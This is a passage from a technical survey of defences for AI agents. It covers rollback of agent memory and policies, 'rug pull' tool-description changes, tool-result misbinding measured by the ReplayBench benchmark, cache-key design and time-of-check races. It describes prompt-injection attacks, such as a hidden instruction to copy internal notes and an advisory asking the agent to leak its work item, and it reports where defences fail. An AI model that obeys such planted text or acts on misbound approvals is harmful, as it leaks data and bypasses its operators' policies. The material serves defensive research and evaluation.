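3. The ledger returns entry 18, signed together with the nonce, so an attacker can't replay its answer from when entry 17 was the latest.
4. The guard compares both the entry number and the digest with its own. If either differs, it aborts the query before the model sees anything.
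5. If they match, the guard keeps the verified state in protected memory, so that the agent works from the text the guard checked and not from a file that may have changed since.
6. The agent plans and calls its tools.
7. The guard works out what the next state will be, without changing any files yet. It seals a record of this pending update and commits the new digest as entry 19.
8. When the ledger returns a signed receipt, the guard writes the changes to disk.

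If the attacker restores everything from the time of version 1, the local number is 17 and the ledger's is 18. If the attacker restores only AGENTS.md, the numbers match but the digests don't. The query fails in both cases, and also if the guard can't reach the ledger.

The order of steps 7 and 8 lets the guard recover from a crash without treating the crash as an attack. On restart, the guard compares the pending record with the ledger. If the ledger is still at 18, the update never took effect and the guard discards the record. If the ledger is at 19 with the expected digest, the guard finishes writing the changes. The record contains the model's output and the tool results, so the guard doesn't have to run the model again, which might produce a different answer. This protects only the local state, because the tools have already run by step 7 and repeating the query could repeat their effects.

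### Edits the user makes

A user who edits AGENTS.md from version 1 to version 2 also breaks the match with the ledger, and the guard can't distinguish the edit from tampering. So the user approves the change, naming the file and its exact text before and after. At the next query, the guard confirms that the file has the new text, substitutes the old text in memory and checks the resulting digest against the ledger. The agent then works from version 2, and the guard commits it with the query's other changes. Nobody can reuse the approval after a later edit, because the old text would no longer match the ledger's latest state.

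The edit is unprotected until that next query commits because, in the protocol as written, the guard holds the edit's approval only in memory. An attacker could crash the agent right after that approval and restore version 1, which would still match the latest entry. The agent would then resume with Reviewer-A approved. Anyone who urgently needs to withdraw a reviewer's approval should run a query straight after the edit is approved, even a trivial one.

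### Going back on purpose

Sometimes the operator wants to restore an old state, for instance after harmful text has entered memory. ElephantAgent records this as a new event. The guard verifies the history and passes it to an auditor, who looks for the earliest step where something went wrong. The guard restores the last good snapshot before that step and makes it the first entry of a new ledger. It also closes the old ledger with a final marker that no state can match, so the attacker can't bring back the pre-recovery state.

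The restored snapshot may be out of date. If the harmful text arrived before the user switched to version 2, recovery brings back version 1 and Reviewer-A with it. Jin and colleagues leave the user to re-apply such updates. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that recovery can re-grant a revoked permission in this way. It counts only 27 works out of 435 that expose any rollback mechanism. An operator could reduce the risk by having the receiver re-fetch every policy from its source after a restore, before the agent acts on any.

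### The ten-trial comparison

Jin and colleagues built ElephantAgent into DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents, and called the result ElephantDSH. They ran two attacks against ElephantDSH, the original harness and five existing defences.

In the rollback test, the attacker restores version 1 of AGENTS.md as described above. The other test is a "rug pull", in which a provider changes a tool's description after the tool has been approved. Here, a review service starts with a harmless description, and its operator later adds a hidden instruction to copy any internal notes into the text the agent submits. Many clients don't show such changes to the user.

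The table shows how many times out of ten the protected content reached the attacker. All seven systems used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| System | What it checks | Changed tool description | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Signatures and ancestry of memory entries | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Whether reasoning drawn from different memories agrees | 10 | 7 |
| MCP Tool Pinning | Hashes of approved tool descriptions | 0 | 10 |
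| ACE | Flow of information in plans made from trusted input | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Tool results, keeping only the data the task needs | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek Harness | Nothing added | 5 | 10 |
| ElephantDSH | Digest of tools and memory against the ledger | 0 | 0 |

The model refused the hidden instruction in half the trials on the unprotected harness, but it never rejected the old policy. A-MemGuard stopped three rollbacks because its checking model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task.

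### Pinning a tool's description

Tool pinning did as well as ElephantDSH against the changed description, and it is much simpler. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its description. Each time the tool's server sends the description again, the client recomputes the hash and blocks the tool if it differs. A harmless rewording also blocks the tool, so the user has to approve updates. Pinning can't detect a description that was malicious from the start, or a service that keeps its description and changes what it does with the data.

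Pins can roll back with the store. If a user approved one tool description, later found it dangerous and approved a safer one, restoring the old pins would make the check accept the dangerous one again. Jin and colleagues say this is why pinning failed the rollback test. But in their case both services have the same tool description, and the attack changes only AGENTS.md, which the pins don't cover. The check would apparently have passed even if the pins had been stored on another machine.

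### How much the comparison supports

The small sample matters less for ElephantDSH than for the other systems. Comparing the same two digests always gives the same result, so ten trials mainly confirm that the software makes the comparison. The other systems' results depend partly on the model, and the test used only one. With the changed description, MemLineage and A-MemGuard leaked in all ten trials, twice as often as the harness with no defence. Jin and colleagues don't explain this difference, but the baselines may have presented the tools to the model differently.

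The choice of rivals is a bigger problem. None of the five was designed to detect a restored store, so the results in the rollback column follow from their designs. In Ouyang and Hou's threat model for MemLineage, the attacker can add to memory only through paths the agent already permits. The model explicitly excludes compromise of the host, which is trusted to protect the reference copy of the log's root, so it doesn't cover an attacker who restores files on the host's disk. MemLineage doesn't inspect tool descriptions either. Jin and colleagues also had to use a third party's version of it, because the original code is unreleased. A comparison with a plain counter, or with a digest on a second server, would have shown more clearly what the ledger adds.

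Jin and colleagues also attacked their own mechanism by altering memory files, impersonating the ledger, crashing the guard just after a commit and restoring states from before a recovery. They tried 14 variants ten times each, and all 140 attacks failed. An independent test would still be useful because the same team designed the attacks and the defence.

Much of the work went into finding every path by which text reaches the model. The harness automatically reloads AGENTS.md whenever the agent's file tools touch the workspace, so the team replaced that loader with one the guard controls. A tool's definition could also change after a request was inspected but before it was sent, so the team added a final check. In four controlled tests, the harness sent the changed definition every time without the check and never with it. The guard has about 12,000 lines of code, and anyone adapting it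 to another harness would have to search for that harness's paths to the model again.

### What it costs

Both versions of the harness completed all five coding tasks in all ten trials. With random variation in the model's response time removed, ElephantDSH took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long as the original, compared with 1.03 to 1.08 times using the raw medians. It added about 0.6 seconds to each simple task and 1.0 seconds to the hardest.

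Most of the extra time goes into encoding, hashing and saving state on the agent's own machine. Requests to the ledger took only about 60 milliseconds per trial, but all the machines were in one data centre, and a more distant ledger would be slower. The local processing time grows with the size of the state. In a separate test, a step took 45 milliseconds with 733 KB of state and 97 milliseconds with 2,911 KB. Without the guard, it took 22 or 23 milliseconds regardless of size. Jin and colleagues attribute the growth to their implementation, which hashes the whole state every time, and suggest hashing only what has changed.

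Reduced availability is probably the larger drawback. If the ledger loses a majority of its nodes, the agent stops. The test setup had three nodes on one machine and two on another, so losing the first machine would have stopped the agent. A real deployment would spread the nodes more widely.

### The trusted hardware

The agent, the guard and the ledger all run in trusted execution environments, areas that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of which program is running, and the guard checks this evidence before relying on the ledger. Jin and colleagues used Intel's version, TDX.

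Without this protection, an attacker with full control of the host could switch off the guard. The guarantee therefore depends on the hardware, the software inside the protected area, the guard being impossible to bypass, and key management. In the experiments, the secret keys came from local files, but a production system should release them only to software whose identity has been verified.

An operator who mainly worries about honest mistakes, such as an administrator restoring the wrong backup, needs much less. A digest and a counter in an ordinary database would expose the mistake, provided that the database has its own administrator and backups.

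### What the anchor lets through

ElephantAgent checks that the agent has the latest state it committed, but that state may still contain something harmful. Jin and colleagues tested this with a package advisory, a notice about a software release, to which an attacker had added text asking the agent to include its current work item in its next request. The agent read the advisory as part of its job, and the guard recorded the result as an authorized change. Later queries passed the check with the advisory still in memory.

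Recovery worked in all ten trials. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, identified the correct step each time and raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions. However, every trial used the same kind of notice, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method handles subtler ones. An audit also cannot undo anything the agent has already sent.

An attacker can also tamper with files that the digest doesn't cover. When the host rewrote a saved copy of the advisory in the workspace, every continuity check passed, and the notice entered memory as an ordinary tool result. If the release agent reads the deploy rule from a replica through a tool, the digest doesn't cover that replica either.

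The anchor also doesn't help detect an update that never arrived. If version 8 never reached the release agent, the agent's latest committed state still contains version 7, and the digests match. The agent still has to query the policy service or rely on an expiry date.

### Restoring only part of the state

The digest in ElephantAgent covers tools and memory together, so nobody can restore one without the other. Some agents save their state in separate pieces. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a case on the agent Hermes, whose checkpoints cover workspace files but not the agent's security verdicts. The agent removes a malicious payload from an add-on, runs a trusted security check and records a pass. The user then rolls the workspace back to a checkpoint from before the removal, which restores the malicious version but leaves the pass in place. Both the file and the verdict are genuine,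 but the verdict applies to the cleaned version. If the verdict had included that version's hash, it would not have matched the restored file.

Part of the state may also be on the server that runs the model, which can keep its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed to avoid repeating them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests on seven families of open-weight models in which saved calculations from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. The abandoned text was no longer in the request, so a digest of the request would have matched. According to the paper, the problem probably occurs mainly where one server session continues across the rollback. Starting a new session after a restore should avoid it.

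### Lighter anchors

A replicated ledger on trusted hardware is the heaviest of several options. The others each omit something.

| Anchor | What is outside the store | What the receiver gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic counter | One number that can only rise | History, easy crash recovery, moving between machines |
| Signed snapshot with a short life | The publisher's list of current versions, and a clock | Protection of the agent's own notes, and certainty until the snapshot expires |
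| Comparing views | What other receivers have seen | Immediate detection, and any protection for a receiver on its own |

### A monotonic counter

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2025) summarizes how earlier systems used a hardware counter to detect rollbacks. On each write, the system hashes every object, hashes those hashes into one digest, combines the digest with the counter's current value and signs the result. On each read, it verifies the signature, compares the stored counter value with the hardware counter and checks the data against the digest. If the store containing version 7 was signed when the counter was at 41 and the counter has since reached 42, the restored store fails the counter check.

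*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of hardware counters. First, if the machine crashes after raising the counter but before saving the new state, the store is one behind on restart, just as it would be after an attack. Second, the counters are slow, often taking several milliseconds per increment, although this delay is small compared with a call to a large model. Third, the counter belongs to one machine, so an agent that moves to another server loses access to it. Burke and colleagues add that newer trusted hardware, including the TDX that ElephantAgent uses, has no built-in counter and needs a separate chip or service.

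A bare counter also rejects restores that the operator intended. Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, allows them by recording each one as a new state. To restore release 41, for example, it creates state 43 with the contents of 41 and logs who requested the restore and why.

The list of available backups needs the same protection. Otherwise, an attacker can show the administrator an outdated list with its matching seal, and the administrator may pick a vulnerable release that the organization had already ruled out. Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback. To prevent it, Rebound includes the history and eligibility of each version in its latest seal. In tests on GitLab's release pipelines, Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and increased the time for complex ones by under 5%.

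### A signed snapshot of current versions

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for securing software updates, on which work began in 2009. A receiver of policies has much the same problem as a computer fetching updates from a mirror it doesn't trust. The Update Framework's *Security* page describes several attacks that apply almost directly:

- Rollback: the mirror serves files older than those the client has already seen.
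- Freeze: the mirror keeps serving the same files, so the client never learns of new ones.
- Mix-and-match: the mirror serves genuine files that were never current at the same time. The current deploy rule might come with last year's list of approved reviewers, including someone who has since left.
- Fast-forward: an attacker publishes an absurdly high version number, so that every later genuine update looks like a rollback.

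TUF's answer is to sign a statement about the whole collection as well as the individual files. A snapshot file lists the current version number of each file that describes the content. A small timestamp file gives the snapshot's hash and expires quickly, so an automated process keeps signing new ones. Applied to policies, the client's checks would run as follows:

1. Fetch the timestamp file. Check its signature, confirm that its version number hasn't fallen and reject it if it has expired.
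2. Fetch the snapshot. Check that its hash matches the timestamp file, that no version number in it is lower than in the last snapshot the client stored, and that no file has disappeared from the list.
3. Fetch the description of the deploy rule, check its version against the snapshot, then check the rule's own hash.

Expiry dates limit how long a freeze attack can last, and the snapshot prevents an attacker from combining files from different versions. Under TUF, the publisher recovers from a fast-forward attack by replacing the affected keys. Clients then delete their stored version numbers and start again.

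This would catch something ElephantAgent misses. The current snapshot would show a release agent that version 8 exists, even if the agent had never received it. But the rollback check compares new files with the ones the client has saved on disk. If an attacker restores that disk to an earlier state and also controls the mirror, the client compares old files with old files. Only the expiry date then limits the damage, as it does when an attacker withholds a new revocation list. The publisher's snapshot also can't cover the agent's private memory, because the publisher never sees it.

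A programming error can disable the check against saved versions even if nobody touches the disk. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists such a flaw in go-tuf, a TUF client. For every file except the root file, go-tuf ignored the saved version and compared the new one with zero, so every version passed. Signatures still verified, so nothing would have looked wrong in normal use. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw, which a test that serves an old file would have exposed.

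### Comparing what receivers have seen

An attacker who controls the policy store could fork it by running two copies, giving version 7 to the release agent and version 8 to the audit agent. Each agent sees an orderly history, so neither can detect the fork alone.

Brandenburger and colleagues' protocol, Lightweight Collective Memory, makes a fork hard to hide. Like related protocols, it includes in each request evidence of the history the sender has seen, such as a hash chain. If the release agent's next request reaches the copy that the audit agent uses, the histories conflict and the protocol reports it. To avoid detection, an attacker who has separated two agents must therefore keep them on separate copies forever. A single direct message between the agents, giving the latest entry number and its hash, is also enough to reveal the fork.

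The release agent may ship something before a rollback is detected, but the protocol lets an agent wait. Each reply includes the number of the latest operation that a chosen share of the clients, typically a majority, has also observed. The release agent could use this number to hold a release until a majority of agents had seen the state it relied on. If most agents were idle overnight, this would delay the release until morning.

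The protocol needs no hardware counter, and the service can move between machines. A data store using the protocol ran at 72% to 98% of its speed on trusted hardware without the protocol. The protocol still needs trusted hardware on the server and assumes that all clients are honest. Each client also has to keep a small record of what it has seen, and an attacker who restores an older copy of the client's disk rolls back that record too.

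Independent witnesses can stand in for other receivers. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) describes witnesses that countersign a log's checkpoints (signed statements of its current root) after checking that the log has only been appended to. If the release agent accepts only countersigned checkpoints, the log's operator can't easily show it a version that no one else sees. The signatures on an old checkpoint still verify, though, so the agent also has to check how recent the checkpoint is.

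## Tying cached tool results to the task that produced them

Suppose the release agent asks whether build 513 passed its tests. The reply is "all tests passed", but the test service produced that result ten minutes ago for build 512. The result has a valid signature and hasn't expired, and the agent's store is up to date and hasn't been rolled back. If the agent ships build 513 because of this reply, it ships untested code.

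In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define tool-result misbinding using a function B(r, C), which is 1 if the result r is correctly bound to the execution context C and 0 if it isn't. The context includes the task, the state of the outside world and the point the run has reached. Misbinding occurs when an agent takes a result from the context that produced it, where B = 1, and uses it unaltered in another context, where B = 0. The definition doesn't include a way to compute B, so a practical check has to compare something simpler, such as an identifier or a counter.

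In one example, an agent looks up the status of order 1837. The result then reaches a separate task to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

### How results reach the wrong task

Ordinary bugs can cause misbinding without an attacker. CVE-2026-25536 is a flaw in MCP's TypeScript SDK, the library many developers use to build MCP servers. The SDK handles connections through an object called a transport, which keeps track of where to send each reply. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) explains what could happen when a server reused one transport for several clients:

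1. Client A sends a request with ID 0. The transport records that the reply to request 0 goes to A.
2. Before the server replies, client B sends its first request. The SDK's clients all count from 0, so this request also has ID 0, and B's connection replaces A's in the transport's records.
3. The server finishes A's request, and the transport sends the reply to B.

B is expecting a reply to request 0, so it can't reject this one based on the ID. The bug affected every type of request, including tool calls. It required two clients to be active at once and was most common on servers that keep no sessions. The same advisory covers a related bug in which a server object shared between connections could send progress updates, or requests for a user's input, to the wrong client.

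OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected. Version 1.26.0 raises an error when a server reuses these objects unsafely. The fix keeps clients apart but doesn't make their request IDs unique. The flaw also exposed software built on the SDK. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), clients of the mcp-handler package could end up sharing authentication context as well as tool results.

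Zhi and colleagues also cite a March 2026 production report about LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of a framework for agent workflows. State from one thread (a separate conversation or run) contaminated another and affected its later tool calls. The report's title describes one agent object handling several invocations at once. *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, a forum discussion of the Python version, describes a similar problem in which two simultaneous runs can share a list of message handlers, so one run's messages appear in the other's output.

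Standard tests can miss such bugs. In *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a developer ran LangGraph's conformance tests on three checkpoint stores, one of which was designed to let any number of workers write to the same thread. All three passed because none of the 89 test clauses involves two writers.

Saved results can also cause problems within a single conversation. In *Agent with Checkpointer Reusing Tool Results in Continuing Conversations*, juancarlos_la reports that an agent reused old tool results when the developer expected a new call. The cause is unclear, but the agent ran on a Claude 3 model from early 2024, which may have treated the earlier results as good enough.

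### How ReplayBench works

ReplayBench, the benchmark in *TRAP*, creates misbinding on purpose to measure what agents do next. Its 19 scenarios range from email and payments to software releases and smart-home control. In each test, a source run makes a real tool call, and the benchmark stores the result and later delivers it, unchanged, to a target run where it isn't valid. There are four failure templates:

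| Template | What is wrong with the result | Example for the release agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | It concerns another task's object | Build 512's test result, used for build 513 |
| Stale context | The situation that justified it has changed | An approval the reviewer has withdrawn |
| Duplicate effect | The agent has already acted on it | The same approval, delivered again after the release |
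| Out of order | It arrives at the wrong point in the workflow | An earlier approval, delivered after a cancellation |

The result can travel by three routes. In durable recovery, a recovery process reads it from a permanent event store. In queue redelivery, a worker takes it from a message queue. In cache resume, the target run restores it from a saved session. Zhi and colleagues built these routes themselves to resemble common designs, so their findings don't show that any particular product has the flaw.

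The benchmark records four stages:

1. Delivery: the misbound result becomes visible to the agent.
2. Wrong action: the agent proposes an action that is incorrect for its current task.
3. Acceptance: the software that executes actions lets it through.
4. Final-state error: a separate checker finds the wrong outcome in the sandbox, the isolated test environment.

An agent that ignores the misbound result stops the failure at stage 2. A runtime check can stop it at stage 1 or 3.

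### How often agents acted on another task's result

The main experiment tested cross-task replay with eight models, three agent frameworks and seven scenarios, usually with ten trials per combination. On average, the agent left the sandbox in the wrong final state in 64.9% of trials. In 64 of the 168 combinations, it did so every time.

The table shows each model's mean error rate, followed by a comparison with prompt injection in the file-sharing scenario on one framework, LlamaIndex. For the injection test, the researchers added an instruction to the same result, telling the agent to act on the wrong file.

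| Model | Cross-task replay, all combinations | Replay, file sharing | Prompt injection, file sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.967 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.943 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.843 | 0.90 | No valid runs |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.610 | 0.20 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
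| Claude Opus 5 | 0.019 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made no errors when the result contained a malicious instruction, but they usually acted on the result when it was unaltered. Training a model to reject injected instructions may therefore do little to prevent errors from misbinding, because a misbound result contains nothing suspicious.

The model accounted for about 74% of the variation in error rates, and the framework for less than 1%. The replay route didn't matter much either. With GPT-5.5 in the email and file-sharing scenarios, error rates were between 0.70 and 1.00 on all three routes.

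These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use because of how the task was worded. In the email case whose instructions Zhi and colleagues print, the user asks the agent to verify attachment B, but adds that if verification is still in progress, the agent may act on an approved object already visible in the session. The replayed result shows that attachment A is approved. Sending attachment A is a mistake, but the instructions almost encourage it. Claude Opus 5's low error rate shows that a model can still get these tasks right, though more typical instructions might have reduced the other models' errors.

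Small samples make individual rates uncertain too. When the researchers increased the number of trials in three GPT-5.5 tests from 10 to 30, the error rate rose from 0.80 to 0.93 for email and from 0.70 to 0.87 for file sharing, and stayed at 1.00 for calendars. Qwen3.8-Max's file-sharing error rate rose from 0 to 0.07.

### When the object is right but the result isn't valid

Qwen3.8-Max did well in the file-sharing scenario when the replayed result contained the wrong file name. When the file name was right but the result was stale, duplicated or out of order, the model failed every trial on all three frameworks. It could apparently detect a different file name but not an approval that no longer applied.

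Most other models did no better. With eight models and three frameworks, the error rate was 1.00 in 22 of the 24 model-framework combinations for stale results and in 21 of 24 for each of the other two templates. Claude Opus 5 accounted for several of the eight exceptions, but GPT-5.6-Sol accounted for one, so Claude Opus 5 must have failed every trial in at least two of its nine framework-template combinations.

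As in Shen and colleagues' tests of withdrawn policies, the models may have had little chance of getting these cases right, because the replayed results usually didn't include an age or version. The high error rates are therefore better evidence of missing information than of poor judgement.

Zhi and colleagues also report a mean error rate of 0.989 for the full benchmark. It comes from one model and one framework, GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, and three-quarters of the combinations use the templates in which the object is right, so it is not an average for current models.

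### Telling the model about age and revocation

The researchers also tested whether more information about the replayed result would help GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex in the file-sharing scenario. They added fields for the result's age, a logical epoch (a label for the period in which it was valid) and a state version. The error rate stayed at 1.00 for fresh and intermediate-age results but fell to 0.60 for very stale ones.

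These tests used cross-task replay, so even the fresh results concerned the wrong file. The model had no reason to reject the fresh results for their age. The very stale results are more informative because their age field was "high_stale", and the model still acted on them in six of ten trials.

A second test changed the environment after the approval. Changing the file's state left the error rate at 1.00, while telling the model that the authorization had been revoked reduced it to 0.20. In one of the remaining failures, the model shared the file without mentioning the revocation. The warning is useful, but a release process that fails on one revocation in five isn't safe, and ten trials leave the true rate quite uncertain.

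Making the tasks less alike helped in only one scenario. When the replayed result came from a calendar check, the agent never used it to send an email attachment. But when the result came from verifying a payee, the agent used it to share a file in every trial.

### Three checks at the tool gateway

*TRAP* also tests three defences in the tool gateway, the software between the agent and its tools. None of them changes the model's prompt.

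| Defence | What the gateway stores | When it rejects | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-ID binding | The ID of the call the task is waiting for | On delivery, if the result has a different call ID | A result that becomes invalid after delivery |
| One-shot ticket | A single-use ticket for each result, tied to a session | On action, if the ticket is used or from another session | A withdrawn approval whose ticket is unused |
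| World-state epoch | A counter for each object, which rises when its state changes | On action, if the result's epoch isn't the object's current one | A change that doesn't raise the counter |

The last column follows from how the defences work and isn't something the researchers tested.

With call-ID binding, the gateway assigns a unique ID, such as c-90, to the release agent's request for build 513's tests and records that the task is waiting for that call's result. If a queue delivers the result of call c-84, which concerned build 512, the IDs don't match and the gateway withholds the result from the model. The IDs must be unique across all the tasks that share the gateway, or the CVE-2026-25536 problem returns.

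Call-ID bindings also have to survive a crash. If the test service finishes while the agent is down, the restored agent should still get the result, so the gateway has to save the pending call ID with the rest of the task. MCP avoids part of this problem by no longer redelivering messages over HTTP. According to the Model Context Protocol's draft changelog, a client that loses its connection must resend the request with a new ID, though repeating a request that has already taken effect creates other risks.

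With one-shot tickets, the model can still see the misbound result but can't act on it. The gateway requires an unused ticket from the current session for every action that changes something. The first release uses up its ticket, so if the same approval arrives again, the second release fails. But if a reviewer approves build 513 and then withdraws the approval before the agent acts, the ticket is still unused, and a check on tickets alone would accept the withdrawn approval. The stale-context test didn't cover this case because the agent had already used the ticket.

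World-state epochs are better suited to withdrawals. Suppose the reviewer's approval carries epoch 4 for build 513. Withdrawing the approval raises the build's epoch to 5, and the gateway then rejects any action based on the old approval. Shipping or cancelling the build also raises the epoch, so the gateway can reject actions based on duplicate or out-of-order results too. However, the epoch belongs to the object named in the result. If the policy service replaces version 7 of the deploy rule with version 8, build 513's epoch doesn't change unless somebody has linked it to the rule.

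Epochs also stopped cross-task replay in the tests, but Zhi and colleagues don't explain how. If build 512 hasn't changed, its cached result still has the correct epoch for build 512. To reject it in a task about build 513, the gateway would have to compare that epoch with build 513's, or use epochs that can't match across tasks. An operator who implements epochs as plain counters should also check the object's identity.

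### Why matching the object isn't enough

As a simpler baseline, the researchers tested checking only the object's identity. The gateway compared the object ID in the result with the object of the current task, both on delivery and before the action. This blocked every cross-task replay but failed on every duplicate. When an agent tried to share a file a second time, the file's ID was the same as before, so the gateway couldn't tell that the agent had already shared it.

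The baseline also let through all ten wrong actions for stale results and all ten for out-of-order results. The recorded final-state error rate for both is zero only because the test procedure reset the sandbox before the final check, so anyone comparing defences by that rate alone would badly overrate the baseline.

### How much the perfect defence scores mean

All three gateway defences reduced the final-state error rate to zero, with no false refusals and full recovery. The tests used one model (GPT-5.5), one framework (LlamaIndex), and two scenarios. The file-sharing scenario covered all four templates, while the email scenario covered only cross-task replay.

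A fixed comparison blocks the errors, as with ElephantAgent's digest check, so the small selection of models matters less. With tickets and epochs, GPT-5.5 still proposed the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, and the gateway rejected it each time. A different framework is a bigger risk because it might have a route to the tools that bypasses the gateway.

The recovery scores are weaker evidence. After blocking the replay, the researchers turned it off, set up a state in which one legitimate action was possible, and had the agent obtain a new result. They excluded trials in which this recovery phase didn't finish, so a trial could be dropped rather than lower the score if a defence prevented the agent from finishing. The procedure also didn't test whether a defence would let the agent legitimately reuse an old result.

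### Which results tasks may share

Some cached tool results are worth reusing because they save time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested caches on records of real agent traffic. For an agent that answers questions by searching, keeping results for ten minutes eliminated 35.2% of redundant search calls and saved 27 hours of search time, or 19.3% of the total. A similar cache for web pages eliminated 11.65% of another agent's redundant fetches and saved 16.5% of its fetching time. These figures measure speed, not whether the reused results were still correct.

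A search result may be useful for many tasks, but an approval usually applies only to the task it was given for. *ToolCaching* warns that caching commands indiscriminately can cause unsafe behaviour. If a cache returns the stored reply to an earlier "deploy" command instead of running the new one, the agent treats the deployment as done when it hasn't happened.

For the release pipeline, a reasonable policy would be:

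| Result | Example | Who may reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by its arguments and the same for everyone | The contents of a public package with a given hash | Any task |
| Dependent on the caller | A list of files the user may open | Tasks for the same verified user |
| Dependent on changing state | The current deploy rule | Any task for an explanation, but an action needs a new check |
| An approval | A reviewer's consent to release build 513 | The task it was issued for, once |
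| A receipt for an action | "Build 513 deployed" | Any permitted task, but only as a record of that action |

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lists six operations whose results carry caching instructions, such as listing tools and reading resources. Calling a tool isn't one of them, so a pipeline that caches tool results has to set its own rules. The server marks each cacheable result as public or private. Any user may receive a public result, but a client can reuse a private one only within the same authorization context, so each access token needs its own cache.

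### What the cache key must contain

A cache finds stored results by a key built from the request. Two requests with the same key get the same stored result, so the key has to include everything that could change the result. MCP requires the key to include the method and every parameter that affects the result. It also forbids caching a result that depended on extra input during the exchange, because that input isn't in the key.

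A key for test results might contain these parts:

| Part of the key | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The company's own build server | Another server's result counts |
| Operation and version | Test suite 14 | A pass from an older, easier suite counts |
| All arguments | The hash of build 513's code, and "production" | Build 512's pass counts for build 513 |
| Verified caller | The release agent's account | An agent sees results it has no right to read |
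| Other relevant state | The versions of installed packages | A pass survives a change that would break the build |

With a key like this, one task can reuse another's test result if the code and conditions are identical. A task number in the key would prevent that reuse, so it belongs there only when the result is valid for a single task, as an approval is.

The caller's identity must come from a verified credential, such as a login token, not from a name in the request. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the documentation for its Python SDK, also advises creating a new client when the user changes, because the cache doesn't account for the change. Even results marked public stay with one caller by default. An operator can allow wider sharing, but the documentation warns that the public or private marking doesn't itself restrict access. If a server wrongly marks private data as public,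 the data will then leak to everyone using the shared cache.

Because of a flaw in one security mode, GitHub's MCP server created a single cache for all users with the first user's credentials. It then used those credentials to run some of every later user's queries, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026). tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes a better-known case from 2023, in which a cancelled ChatGPT request left its reply in a shared connection and the next user received it.

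A complete key can still fail if the software encodes or compares it badly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-71433* (2026) describes such a flaw in two LangGraph checkpoint stores, which use namespaces to separate one tenant's data from another's. The stores joined the parts of a namespace with dots, then searched for anything that began with the resulting string. A search for "customer.1" could also return data stored under "customer.10". Keeping the parts separate and requiring an exact match would prevent this.

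Simplifying a cache key too far can merge requests that should stay separate. For example, software might treat "?tenant=a" and "?tenant=b" as the same server and give one customer's data to the other. MCP's Python SDK keeps the server's address exactly as the developer typed it, apart from removing any username and password, so two spellings of the same address don't share cached results.

A cache can also defeat call-ID binding. If the release agent makes call c-90 and the cache returns a result from call c-84, the gateway must either reject a legitimate cached result or relabel it as c-90. Once relabelled, any result the cache returns will pass, including one for build 512 if the cache key omits the build. To avoid relying on the new label alone, the gateway can store the original call ID, arguments and epoch with the cached result. It can then check that the arguments match the current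 call before delivering the result, and that the epoch matches the object's current epoch before allowing an action.

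## Checking again at the moment of action

At 11:29, the release agent requests the current deploy rule from the policy service and gets version 7, which is signed, unexpired and still in force. The admission check accepts it as grounds for a release. The model then reads the release notes, plans the rollout and calls two more tools. At 11:30, the policy service publishes version 8, under which one approval is not enough. The agent starts the deploy at 11:31 with one approval, so the release breaks the current rule even though every check was correct when it ran.

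In a time-of-check to time-of-use race, something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. In the textbook case, a program checks a file's permissions and then opens the file by name, but in between somebody makes the name point to a different file. Agents leave much more time for this to happen. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of several agents working on the same systems, contrasts database transactions that last milliseconds with agent tasks that take minutes or even hours, mostly spent waiting for the model. Agents also read widely, so more of what they read can change. And a value stays in the context as first read, so the model keeps treating it as current.

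Updating the agent's memory may not help, because the update doesn't change decisions the agent already made from that memory (*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, 2026). If version 8 reaches the release agent's replica at 11:30, its existing plan still contains the step "deploy with one approval". The paper proposes linking each plan to its inputs and checking those inputs when an action is ready. A mismatch triggers a new plan, and missing evidence blocks the action.

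There is little research on this problem in agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and put only two in this category. Rashidi also cites a flaw, CVE-2025-59536, as the same kind of race. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In that case the action came before the check, whereas the release agent acts too long after it.

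### How many tasks have the gap

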